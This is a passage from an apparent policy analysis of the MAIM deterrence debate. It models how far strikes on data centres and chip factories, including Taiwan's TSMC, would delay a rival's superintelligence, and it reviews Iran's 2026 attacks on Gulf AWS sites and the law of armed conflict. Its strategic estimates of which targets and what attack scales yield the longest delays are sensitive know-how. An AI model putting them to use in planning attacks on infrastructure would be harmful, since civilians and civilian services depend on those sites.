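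Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. In war games he has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both sides kept going at a slower pace. He has not seen even kinetic strikes halt AI development in these games, though he admits the sample is limited.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway, but think that MAIM would still be useful. A state that fears sabotage has to spend money protecting its data centres, which leaves less for research. It may also choose a less alarming method than a recursion. This plausibly defends the more modest claim that threats of sabotage would slow a race, but the hope in the original paper was that they would discourage states from racing for dominance at all.

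### Provoking the war it should prevent

Rehman and colleagues warn that MAIM could become "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government would watch the other's research with near-paranoia, not knowing when the critical moment had come. Mazarr thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because the Cold War superpowers avoided direct war when neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first.

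*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is broadly sympathetic to deterrence, identifies a related danger. If developers learned to protect their projects well against cyberattack and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, and governments would have to choose between accepting a rival's project and bombing it.

Hendrycks and Khoja repeat that critics blame MAIM for the dangers of the race. A government that believed a rival was about to dominate it might attack even without a doctrine telling it to. Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the best models. In their view, clear warnings and small first steps would make such a war less likely. They also reject the RAND authors' description of the threats as unilateral and coercive. They think those words apply to the state seeking total dominance,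 and that a rival that sabotages the attempt is defending itself.

Who is right depends partly on whether governments already see superintelligence as a bid for world domination. Mazarr believes that so far they do not. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. If Mazarr is right, persuading both governments that superintelligence is a bid for domination could frighten them into the conflict that MAIM is supposed to manage. But if they are going to reach that conclusion anyway, they would do better to discuss the escalation ladder first.

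### Dispersing and hardening AI projects

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a state could also make sabotage less effective by training a model across many sites, moving it to another site after an attack, or putting data centres underground. They sketch an American strategy in which Washington would harden its AI projects, conceal their progress, and commit in advance to massive retaliation against any attack. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated MAIM, and it would keep open the possibility of an American victory.

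Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to be put underground easily. Protecting them, the companies' secrets and the chip supply chain would take much time and effort and make the developer much less competitive. Rivals would notice much of this work and could treat it as a sign of hostile intent.

That is a good answer for the near term, but it commits them to the odd position that states should deliberately leave valuable infrastructure exposed. Delaney writes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity at AI companies, so that foreign governments can watch the companies' projects and disrupt them without missiles. But weak security would also help those governments, and perhaps criminals, steal models, which conflicts with the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*.

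### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr's alternative starts from a different forecast, that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. If so, one state may never suddenly gain the ability to disarm another. Mazarr worries more about separate dangers, such as a terrorist group that uses AI to make a pathogen, or an AI system that causes serious harm on its own. Bombing another country's data centres would do little about most of these.

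He calls his strategy "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and would cooperate against dangers that both fear. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make American society harder to hurt, with better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and plans for disasters. It would also disperse, conceal and defend its data centres, so that nobody could expect to gain much from an attack.

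Mueller, who also co-wrote the RAND commentary, has since moved towards a similar view. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient, an approach inspired by the changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

These proposals treat hardened data centres as stabilising, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja think hardening could provoke rivals. The disagreement is largely about how suddenly one state could pull ahead. A well-protected data centre threatens nobody if progress is gradual, and the protection makes attacking it less tempting. But if a recursion could produce a decisive lead within months, the same protection would prevent rivals from stopping the leader before it finished.

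A fast recursion would also make the promises of restraint that Mazarr proposes hard to trust. He concedes that they would not be enough on their own, because the two governments trust each other too little. Delaney doubts that any earlier promise could bind Washington once it had a decisive strategic advantage, since other countries could no longer pressure it. He raises the idea of training American models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, though Washington might not accept such a strict limit.

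### Delaney's estimate

Delaney reviewed this debate in December 2025 and put numbers on it. The essay treats the United States as the leader and China as the possible saboteur, and divides the argument into three premises:

1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney puts this at about 70%.
2. If China expects this, it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. Delaney puts this at about 60%.
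3. If both of these hold, Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney puts this at about 60% as well.

"Near-total disempowerment" means that the Chinese Communist Party has lost power or that China is no longer a great power. Delaney's figure is 70% because Delaney expects China to pay much closer attention to AI in the coming years, but somewhat doubts that its officials will take predictions of American domination seriously.

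On the second premise, the strategic case for sabotage seems strong to Delaney, but leaders might find it psychologically and institutionally hard to start a sabotage campaign. The third premise rests on the view that a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons, and that Americans care more about avoiding a major war than about dominating the world. By slowing its own AI development, China might also make it easier for Washington to yield.

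Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The same numbers imply probabilities for the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect disempowerment | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and Washington does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | about 17% |
| China causes the delay and Washington backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | about 25% |

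The combined probability is sensitive to each guess. If each of the three premises had an 80% chance of being true, it would be about 51%, and at 50% each it would be 12.5%. The premises also depend on one another. China is less likely to act if it expects Washington to retaliate, and Washington is less likely to race if it expects China to act.

None of these figures is a forecast of bombing, because Delaney's second premise covers cyberattacks, untraceable sabotage and assassinations of researchers as well as missile strikes and even nuclear detonations. Delaney thinks the most extreme of these are much less likely than the mildest. A cyberattack that ruined a year of training would satisfy the premise, but a missile strike that delayed American AI by only three months would not. A threat so convincing that China never had to carry it out would not satisfy it either.

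Most of the 42% chance that China both expects disempowerment and causes the delay therefore comes from actions less violent than a missile strike. Kinetic strikes seem most likely in the 17% of cases where China has already done serious damage and Washington refuses to yield, because Beijing would then have to stop or escalate further. Delaney gives no separate probability for such strikes, but thinks attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

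## How much delay attacks on data centres and chip factories would cause

Delaney's estimate depends partly on whether China could delay American AI by at least six months. For missile strikes, the length of the delay depends on how much the attacker can destroy and how quickly the defender can replace it. The 2026 essay *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* uses a quantitative model of both countries to estimate a delay of roughly one to five years, which is far short of stopping a rival permanently.

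### How the strike model works

The model starts from a capability target, expressed as the "effective compute" a developer would need to train an AI that capable. Effective compute combines hardware with the efficiency of the software. If a developer's chips do ten times as many calculations and its algorithms become ten times as efficient, its effective compute grows a hundredfold. The targets come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and correspond to a superhuman AI researcher and to superintelligence.

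The next input is a forecast of how much compute each country will have. It takes global growth from a published projection, and uses Epoch AI's data to divide the compute among countries and sites. China's share of the world's compute starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the date of the attack, because the author expects Washington to cut off some of China's legal imports, smuggled chips and rented compute.

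Software progress also depends on compute, because researchers need chips to run experiments and, increasingly, to run AI systems that design and carry out experiments for them. Destroying chips therefore leaves a developer with less hardware for training and slows its search for better algorithms. The slower search matters a great deal because the author expects hardware to grow by no more than about a thousandfold by 2030, and algorithms to supply the rest of the growth in effective compute.

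The model simulates an attack by removing compute from the forecast. It then recalculates software progress and compares the new date for reaching the forecast's target with the original date. The scenarios vary in the share of compute destroyed, whether the attacker also hits chip factories, whether it strikes once or repeatedly, and whether the defender gives its surviving chips to one developer.

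### A simplified calculation

A much simpler calculation shows why the defender's growth rate matters so much. It is only an illustration, and it leaves out software entirely.

Suppose a country's compute doubles every T months and one attack destroys a share f of what it has. Builders carry on with new sites as planned. The country stays short by the same fixed amount, but that amount matters less and less as the total grows. A level of compute that was due k doublings after the attack arrives late by:

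delay = T × log₂(1 + f / 2ᵏ)

If a country's compute doubles every ten months and an attack destroys 90% of it, the country needs 9.3 months to return to its old level. It reaches twice that level 5.4 months late and four times that level 2.9 months late. Destroying all of its compute would delay the country by at most one doubling time, because it was already going to install as much compute in the next ten months as it owned on the day of the attack.

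The result changes if the attacker also destroys 90% of all new compute as it appears. The country then always has a tenth of the compute it would have had, and needs tenfold growth to make up the difference. With compute doubling every 10 months, that delays it by 10 × log₂(10), or about 33 months, at every level of compute.

Chip factories can go into the same calculation. If the data centres survive but the supply of new chips falls by 90% and never recovers, the delays are as follows:

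| Attack | Delay to the pre-attack level | Delay to twice that level | Delay to four times that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack destroys 90% of installed compute | 9.3 months | 5.4 months | 2.9 months |
| Supply of new chips falls by 90%, data centres survive | none | about 25 months | about 30 months |
| 90% of installed compute and 90% of all new compute lost | 33 months | 33 months | 33 months |

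Bombing data centres (first row) delays the defender most at first, and the effect then wears off. Bombing factories (second row) causes no delay at first, but causes more the further the defender still has to go. The second row somewhat overstates the later delays, since the defender would eventually rebuild its factories.

These delays would shrink in proportion if compute doubled faster. They would be 30% shorter if it doubled every seven months, as the record for compute at a single site has been doing. Better algorithms would also shorten the delays. If algorithms keep doubling what a given amount of compute can achieve every six months, as Sytsma assumes, effective compute doubles in less than four months, and losing nine-tenths of the hardware causes a delay of about 12 months instead of 33. That is at the low end of the rule of thumb from Astral Codex Ten, which equates a tenfold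 difference in compute with one to two years. The delay would be longer than 12 months if a shortage of chips also slowed research on algorithms, as it does in the strike model.

### Minimal, medium and maximal attacks

The strike model has two minimal attacks, one on the largest data centres and one on the chip factories. In the first, the attacker destroys between 50% and 90% of a country's compute. A few dozen sites hold most of it, so conventional weapons could conceivably do this. The attack delays superintelligence very little, because new chips soon replace the destroyed ones.

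Attacking the chip factories would cause a much longer delay, at its peak nearly ten times as long as attacking data centres alone. At most about ten plants make or package the most advanced chips. Losing them would probably remove over 90% of future compute for years, even if the makers of memory and chipmaking machines were not hit. But the delay is longest when the defender is still far from the target. By the time a government has seen a model powerful enough to frighten it, its rival will already have installed most of the chips it needs to reach the target.

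In the medium attack, the state hits data centres and chip factories at once. This adds little to the longest possible delay, but the attack remains effective until later in the race. A defender that has lost its installed chips has to rely on new ones, so losing the factories matters again.

In the maximal attack, the attacker destroys 90% of the compute at the start, cripples the factories, and then destroys 90% of whatever new compute comes online each month, indefinitely. This causes by far the longest delays, partly because a developer's last remaining chips are the most valuable. A developer that loses half its compute drops its least useful experiments, but one that loses nearly all of it has to give up essential ones.

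None of these attacks delayed superintelligence by more than three years when launched in the last year before the defender would otherwise have built it. At that stage, algorithms improve so quickly that even a small number of surviving chips is soon enough to build it.

The author estimates that a delay of several years would require attacking several dozen targets, and calls that figure conservative. The RAND commentary on MAIM gave a figure in the hundreds, but it covered AI-related targets in general, not just the largest data centres and factories. Even among the several dozen, many targets would be on the home territory of a nuclear power. A site can also contain several large buildings, so the number of targets understates the size of the attack.

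A strike would be difficult for either country but harder for China, which would have to destroy many more sites, at a great distance, with armed forces less able to operate overseas. China would also damage its own supply of chips if it attacked the factories that supply the United States. The author considers a first strike by China almost infeasible.

### Handing the surviving chips to one developer

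A country under attack could take over its privately owned compute and give most of it to its leading developer. In the strike model, that developer receives 90% of the surviving chips and 90% of all later ones, and uses them only for AI research and development. Before the attack, it used up to 37% of its compute to serve customers.

If the government gave most of the surviving compute to the leading developer, it could offset much of an attack's effect on that developer's research. In a hypothetical case, the developer owns a quarter of the country's compute and spends 63% of it on research, or about 16% of the national total. An attack that destroyed 90% of all compute would reduce this to 1.6%. If the government then gave the developer 90% of what was left for research, its research would have 9% of the original total, more than half of what it had before the attack.

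In the strike model, this almost cancels out the medium attack. A weaker attack can even help the defender. For example, if China blockaded Taiwan but left American data centres alone, it might alarm Washington into giving one developer far more compute. With the same invented numbers, that developer's research would have 90% of the country's installed compute instead of 16%.

This defence works only once, and only for a country that has not already concentrated its compute. China may well concentrate its compute even without being attacked. The think-tank study *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS in Washington, predicts that Beijing will build clusters of 100,000 or more AI chips so that at least one Chinese developer can stay close to the Americans. The United States has more compute to reassign because it has several competing developers and an enormous commercial AI business. If Washington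 nationalised its AI industry because of the race, before any attack, it would use up much of this protection and leave hospitals, banks and other customers without the AI services they depended on.

### Dispersal and hardening

The model assumes that companies will keep building very large sites, because chips in one place exchange data easily and power and permits are simpler to arrange for one big project than for many small ones. A government could pay companies to spread their chips out instead. In the simplified calculation, if the same attack destroyed 45% of compute rather than 90% because of dispersal, recovery time would fall from 9.3 months to 5.4. Chip factories are much harder to disperse, because each costs billions of dollars and takes years to build.

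Dispersal also makes it harder for the attacker to know what it has missed. Epoch AI's public tracker covers roughly 44% of the world's AI compute, and destroying that share of a country's compute would set the country back by about five months. Intelligence agencies surely know of more sites than the tracker covers, but an attacker would have to find at least 90% of a country's compute before it could destroy that much.

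Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily. But a state would gain a lot from protecting even a small part of its compute. If an attacker kept destroying everything else, the delay in the simplified calculation would be 23 months for a state that could shield a fifth of its chips, old and new, and 33 months for one that could shield only a tenth. The government could reserve the protected chips for its leading developer and leave chips in commercial use exposed.

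### Rebuilding during a war

The most doubtful assumption in the strike model is that the defender keeps building on its original schedule. Private investors pay for most American data centres. Once a foreign government had started bombing data centres, investors would be reluctant to fund new ones and insurers would be reluctant to cover them. The author acknowledges this and assumes that the government would make up the difference, since it would see infrastructure that an enemy thought worth attacking as important enough to fund. That is plausible for the United States, but the government would have to do it during a financial panic and possibly a world war.

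Money would not remove every cause of delay. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres rely on Chinese components and that replacing these suppliers with domestic ones would take years. China would presumably stop deliveries on the first day of a war. It might also have secretly built means of surveillance or sabotage into parts it had already delivered, and sabotage would be a quieter way to disable a data centre than bombing it.

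Electricity is another limit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the United States as struggling to add enough generating capacity for data centres at the current rate of growth. In a Carnegie Endowment financial model of data centres (2026), the time a site takes to start operating matters more than energy prices or taxes, and a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Some of the delay comes from waiting for permits and grid connections, which a government could speed up in an emergency. A shortage of transformers or turbines would be harder to overcome.

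If rebuilding stalled for these reasons, the delay could be much longer than the model estimates. The model covers only attacks on compute, and a real war would bring other losses. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) argues that a war could delay AGI by many years. The losses it lists include damage to power plants and fuel supplies, the destruction of specialised suppliers that make a critical component in a single location, and a collapse in demand that stops investment in chips.

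The strike model assumes that AI speeds up AI research, as in an intelligence explosion, so better algorithms quickly make up for lost chips. The delays would be shorter if this acceleration is stronger than the AI Futures Project expects, and longer if it is weaker, because developers would then need more hardware to reach superintelligence. "One to five years" is therefore best read as the result for a determined government that can still buy parts, in a world where software improves very fast.

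### What the delay would be worth

The author concludes that states should not rely on bombing to hold off superintelligence indefinitely, which seems right. But a delay of a year or two could still help the attacker. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, that period lasts 18 months at full speed, so a three-year delay would be twice as long.

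The average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models is shorter still. If China could delay the Americans by a year without being damaged itself, it would take the lead. An American strike that set China back two years could turn a narrow lead into a large one. The size of such attacks and the retaliation they would invite are therefore stronger arguments against them than the delay being temporary. A counterstrike on China's data centres would leave China further behind than before, since it has less compute to lose and fewer chips to replace it with.

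Timing makes the decision to attack harder. Early attacks need to hit the fewest targets, and destroying chip factories does the most damage then, but a government would have little evidence that superintelligence was coming. Later it might have that evidence, but destroying the factories would matter less and there would be many more data centres to hit.

The essay also argues that time gained by bombing would be less useful to the attacker. The defender would regard the attacker as a mortal enemy and would have little reason to be generous if it won the race anyway. It would probably move its best AI work into protected sites under military control, where outsiders could see less of it. Attackers who wanted time for AI safety research might be especially disappointed, because safety researchers use the same chips as everyone else and a government racing to recover would be unlikely to reserve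 many for them.

*Agreements Have a Clock* points to one way in which a negotiated pause is worse than an attack. Companies keep installing chips during a pause, so they reach each later level of capability with more compute than they would have had otherwise, whereas an attack removes chips. But a pause leaves safety researchers with their compute and does not start a war.

An attacker might gain more from the threat of further strikes than from the delay. China could, for instance, demand inspections of American AI projects in return for stopping, but it would then have to accept inspections of its own. The essay suggests that a nuclear-armed state with no AI infrastructure might threaten both leading countries in this way. Such a state would have no data centres to lose in retaliation, but other targets could still be hit.

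### What each side would lose with Taiwan's factories

Attacking chip factories is the most efficient option in the strike model, and most of the advanced ones are in Taiwan. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips and, as Ben Thompson explained in Stratechery, the AI chips that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, so American companies could not make up for the loss of its factories by switching chip designers. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in January 2026 that customers had told him they were already limited by TSMC's silicon, not by electricity.

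China would lose less, because Huawei can have its AI chips made at SMIC. But China would lose its supply of the Nvidia chips it buys, smuggles and rents. The rest of its economy would suffer too, because Taiwan makes a large share of the ordinary chips used in cars and appliances.

Destroying TSMC would stop the American lead in compute from growing, but the lead would last a long time because the United States would keep the chips it already had. Epoch AI's estimates imply that American owners held roughly 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At its expected 2026 output of 880,000, Huawei would need well over a decade to match that stock, though its production is growing.

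This is a problem for Thompson's argument that China's best response to an unassailable American lead in military AI would be to disable TSMC. By then, the AI would already be running on chips in American data centres. The United States could keep running its existing copies, though losing TSMC would limit how many it could add. To prevent the lead, Beijing would have to attack years earlier, based on a forecast. The danger he describes is therefore more relevant to the present than to the moment when the United States pulls decisively ahead.

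A blockade would let Beijing apply the same pressure without destroying anything, and Beijing could lift it in exchange for concessions. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so a blockade could stop the factories as well as the shipments. Suppose no new chips reached the United States for a year, and compute had been doubling every ten months. If TSMC could then resume at the scale it had planned, the United States would reach four times its earlier compute about four months late. If the blockade also froze TSMC's expansion for that year, the delay would be the full 12 months. A year without chips would be very expensive for American companies, but it would not end American AI development in either case.

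### Whether chip controls make an attack on Taiwan cheaper

Thompson argues more broadly that, as long as China needs chips from TSMC, any war that destroys the factories would hurt China, whether or not the United States makes a sudden breakthrough. In 2020, when the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC, he warned that this would weaken Taiwan's value as a deterrent. By 2025 he thought the United States had increased its own dependence on Taiwan and reduced China's.

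As well as selling Nvidia chips to China, Thompson would let Huawei manufacture its own designs at TSMC, so that it needed SMIC less. He would tighten the ban on chipmaking equipment to keep SMIC from becoming a good substitute for TSMC. He would also subsidise American factories for older kinds of chips and guarantee Intel orders for advanced ones. He describes some of these ideas as distasteful or even dangerous, and accepts that they would "unleash China in terms of AI".

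The strike model supports the mechanism. It lists China's own reliance on Nvidia chips as one reason to think China would not attack the chip supply. US controls would weaken that reason as they cut China off from chips, and controls that worked perfectly would remove it.

How much this would affect a decision about war is less certain. China has accepted that invading Taiwan could bring enormous losses in chips, trade and foreign relations, and AI chips are only part of those losses. Beijing also claimed the island long before TSMC existed. Thompson's remedy would fail if Beijing kept restricting imports of American chips, as it has with the H20 and H200.

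The argument is right that AI denial has a real downside, which supporters of export controls tend to leave out. Even if the controls make China less likely to gain a dangerous AI capability, it would matter a great deal if they also made a war over Taiwan slightly more likely.

### Proposals to disable the factories in an invasion

Some American analysts fear instead that China would capture the factories intact. It could then refuse to sell chips to the United States and use the best ones to modernise its armed forces. These analysts propose that the United States or Taiwan announce that it would destroy the factories if China invaded. CFR has called such threats unnecessary and counterproductive.

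Attacks on TSMC's factories are probably unnecessary because China could not run the factories for long after an invasion. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that an invasion would leave them inoperable: "Nobody can control TSMC by force." They need continual supplies of foreign materials, spare parts and software, and thousands of experienced engineers, many of whom would flee or refuse to cooperate with an occupying army. Nearby fighting could also ruin the factories' extremely precise equipment.

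The threat to destroy Taiwan's chip factories works as a deterrent only if Beijing wants the factories for itself. If it mainly wants to keep American companies from having them, destroying them would achieve that aim. The Taiwanese public would also learn that its closest partner had plans to destroy the island's most valuable industry, which would be unlikely to make people more willing to fight alongside the Americans.

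### How far production has moved by late 2026

TSMC is building factories abroad, but not quickly enough to end the dependence on Taiwan soon. It has raised its planned investment in Arizona from $12 billion to $265 billion. The plans include six chip factories, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre, and in July 2026 TSMC announced plans for several more factories there.

Much of this does not exist yet. Wei said on TSMC's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026 that the second Arizona factory was complete and that workers were installing its equipment (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026). It should begin mass production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned. In March, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) reported that customers had already booked all the capacity of four American factories. TSMC also plans to make advanced chips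 at Kumamoto in Japan, at a cost of about $17 billion (TechInsights, *Hyperscaler Investment Binge Continues*, 2026).

Packaging, the step that joins an AI chip's processor to its high-bandwidth memory, is a less visible weakness. The chip is useless without this step. In January 2026, Thompson noted in Stratechery that chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. TrendForce reported that TSMC was due to start building its first advanced packaging plant in the United States only in 2026. Until such plants open, losing Taiwan could also leave the chips that TSMC makes in Arizona unfinished.

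Most of TSMC's new capacity is still going to Taiwan. Wei said the company would build 13 advanced chip and packaging plants there over the next few years, compared with five or six overseas. It is also considering sites in Texas and has discussed working with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory. TSMC's main research centre remains in Taiwan, and Thompson wrote in 2025 that the Taiwanese government did not allow the company to take its newest manufacturing processes abroad. If TSMC lost its engineers in Taiwan, the Arizona factories might keep running, but they would have trouble moving to the next generation of chips.

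## Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026

In March 2026, Iran damaged three of Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Before then, nobody could check estimates of what bombing data centres would achieve against a real attack on large commercial ones. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, calls the strikes unprecedented and perhaps the first of their kind. Because Iran was already at war and the data centres were in countries without nuclear weapons, the strikes are better evidence of how much damage such attacks do than of whether the United States and China would attack each other.

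### The attacks from March to July

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Iran retaliated by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, which host American forces. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Soon afterwards, another drone damaged an AWS site in Bahrain.

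AWS did not immediately blame Iran. Its first notice, quoted by 404 Media, mentioned only "objects" that had struck a data centre and started a fire. On 2 March it said that drones had hit two sites in the UAE directly and that a drone had struck close to its facility in Bahrain. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* instead attributes the Bahrain damage to debris from a drone that had been shot down. AWS was better placed to know what had damaged its building, but its statement does not settle whether the drone was aimed at the data centre or at something else nearby. The UAE's own statements are not much help with such questions because, according to DW, the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that the authorities repeatedly played down the effects of Iranian drones.

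The attacks continued for months. By 24 March, Reuters had reported a second disruption in Bahrain, though W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) noted that AWS's public dashboard did not list a new event. On 31 March, Iranian state media said Iran would target American companies, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Oracle and Nvidia. According to Georgia Tech, a drone struck an AWS site in Bahrain the next day, and on 2 April Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

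Vogt and Kollars, in their Modern War Institute article, also report damage to the Oracle site, but say Iran published its list of 18 companies after that attack. Georgia Tech's dates, by contrast, make it look as if Iran was carrying out a threat when it struck the site. There may have been more than one list, since The Intercept (2026) described one on 20 March that labelled sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and others "Enemy Technology Infrastructure".

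In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main data centre in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* attributes the claim to Iranian state media, which described the attack as a response to American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant at Darkhovin. AWS's whole Bahrain region had already gone offline in April, so even a successful strike would have interrupted little service, although it could have ruined equipment that engineers still hoped to repair.

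Iran's data centres came under attack too. On 11 March, a missile apparently fired by the United States or Israel hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, cites reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in the city, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

### What Amazon and its customers lost

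AWS groups its data centres into regions. The UAE and Bahrain regions each had three "availability zones" with separate buildings, power, cooling and networks. AWS designs a region to keep working if one zone fails. The first strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, so a bank that backed up its systems in a second zone could lose both copies.

The drones damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to fight the fires damaged them further. Banking, payment, ride-hailing and food delivery services failed across the region, as did some business software.

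Amazon's recovery estimates kept getting longer. At first it expected to need at least a day, according to *Amazon Web Services under fire*. It then told customers to expect a prolonged recovery. After further attacks, an internal memo described some zones as "hard down" and gave no date for a return to normal. Later, Amazon said repairs would take months.

On 15 September, AWS gave up on recovering the data and resources stored only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE's zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company was still working on the other two UAE zones and would say more about Bahrain in early 2027. Amazon had suspended billing in both regions and reportedly given customers $150 million in credits, according to Slashdot's *Iran Strikes On Amazon Data Centers Caused Permanent Loss of Customer Data* (2026).

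Most customers recovered much sooner than the buildings. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) quotes AWS as saying that most of its UAE customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. This was possible because AWS had working computers elsewhere. Latitude Media reports that the first strikes affected only three of the Gulf's 233 operating data centres. If an attacker destroyed most of a large country's compute, customers would have far fewer places to go.

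The Gulf attacks support the claim that a few hits can put a large commercial site out of action for more than six months. Some of that time was due to repeated attacks and continuing danger, which an owner rebuilding during a longer war would also face. The attacks do not test the strike model, because it assumes the loss of most of a country's compute.

### Why Iran attacked data centres

*The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel 2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and cited the sites' role in supporting American military and intelligence networks. Iranian state television said the purpose was "to identify the role of these centres" in that support. Just Security finds it unclear how the Guards could have identified that role by bombing the sites.

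The suspicion that the sites served military purposes had some basis. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military uses AWS to run the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. But there is no public evidence that any armed force used the three damaged sites. The Pentagon normally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, so American forces are unlikely to have relied on these sites for their most sensitive work, according to Just Security.

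Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making investment in Gulf data centres a loyalty test and then using the centres for military purposes. Iran may have seen them in much the same way, but the public evidence about these particular buildings does not fully support this account.

Economic pressure explains more of Iran's choices. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article in Egypt Independent, describes a strategy of answering military strength with economic pain. Iran also attacked its neighbours' refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that Iran wanted to restore deterrence by hurting America's Gulf allies, using up their air defences and imposing economic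 costs. Vogt and Kollars add that Iran used the strikes to punish important American companies and threaten more attacks if it did not get what it wanted.

Iran may also have hit the data centres "because they could be hit", as an NDTV article suggests. They were large and fairly fragile, and they had no air defences of their own. Airports and hotels were hit too, so the damage to data centres does not prove that Iran thought them especially valuable.

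The best evidence that Iran wanted to deny its enemies AI is its threat against Stargate UAE, a $30 billion complex planned for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. The Revolutionary Guards released satellite footage of the site and threatened to attack it, but had not done so by June. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that the strikes on Amazon were meant to create hesitation about the UAE's AI projects. That would be a form of AI denial, since investors who fear an attack can stop a data centre from being built. But AI was also an important part of the Gulf's economic plans, so threatening it could just as well have been economic punishment.

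Iran seems to have wanted mainly to punish states and companies it associated with the American war effort, and to make the war expensive. The July attack fits this best, since Iran presented it as revenge for Darkhovin and the cloud region was already offline. A government trying to slow American AI would have had little reason to start with ordinary cloud sites in Bahrain, because American developers do most of their work in the United States. Weakening the AI that American forces were using against Iran is a more plausible secondary aim, but nobody has shown that the strikes had this effect.

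### When the law allows an attack on a data centre

The law of armed conflict has no special rule for data centres. Like any other object, a data centre is either civilian, in which case nobody may deliberately attack it, or a military objective. The usual test comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to it, but Just Security explains that the test binds them as customary law. An object is a military objective only if it meets both of these conditions:

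1. Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A data centre meets the first condition if it processes military intelligence or helps plan operations, but not if it only stores personnel files for the US Army Corps of Engineers' park rangers. The particular site has to serve the armed forces, or be certain to do so in future, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough. The second condition rules out attacks whose benefits are merely possible.

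A data centre does not become a lawful target just because it once trained a model that the enemy now uses in war, since destroying it would not stop that model from running elsewhere. A site about to train the enemy's next military model might qualify, but the attacker would need better evidence of that plan than a satellite photograph of a large new building.

If there is doubt about a site's role, the attacker must presume that it is civilian. Bombing a data centre to find out whether it has a military role is therefore unlawful, even if it does. If Iranian state television described the motive correctly, its explanation is close to an admission that Iran broke this rule.

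Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. Under the prevailing view, military use can make the whole building a military objective, but the proportionality rule still prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Good backups reduce that advantage because the armed forces can switch to a copy elsewhere, which makes it harder to justify destroying a building full of civilian services.

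Lawyers disagree about whether damage to civilian servers inside such a building counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel hold that it does not when the building is a single, indivisible target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that it does. Under the ICRC's approach, the attacker would also have to consider a cyber operation against the military's servers alone if that would be equally effective. The American view would make it easier for an enemy to justify bombing American commercial data centres that also serve the Pentagon, and the United States has more data centres than any other country.

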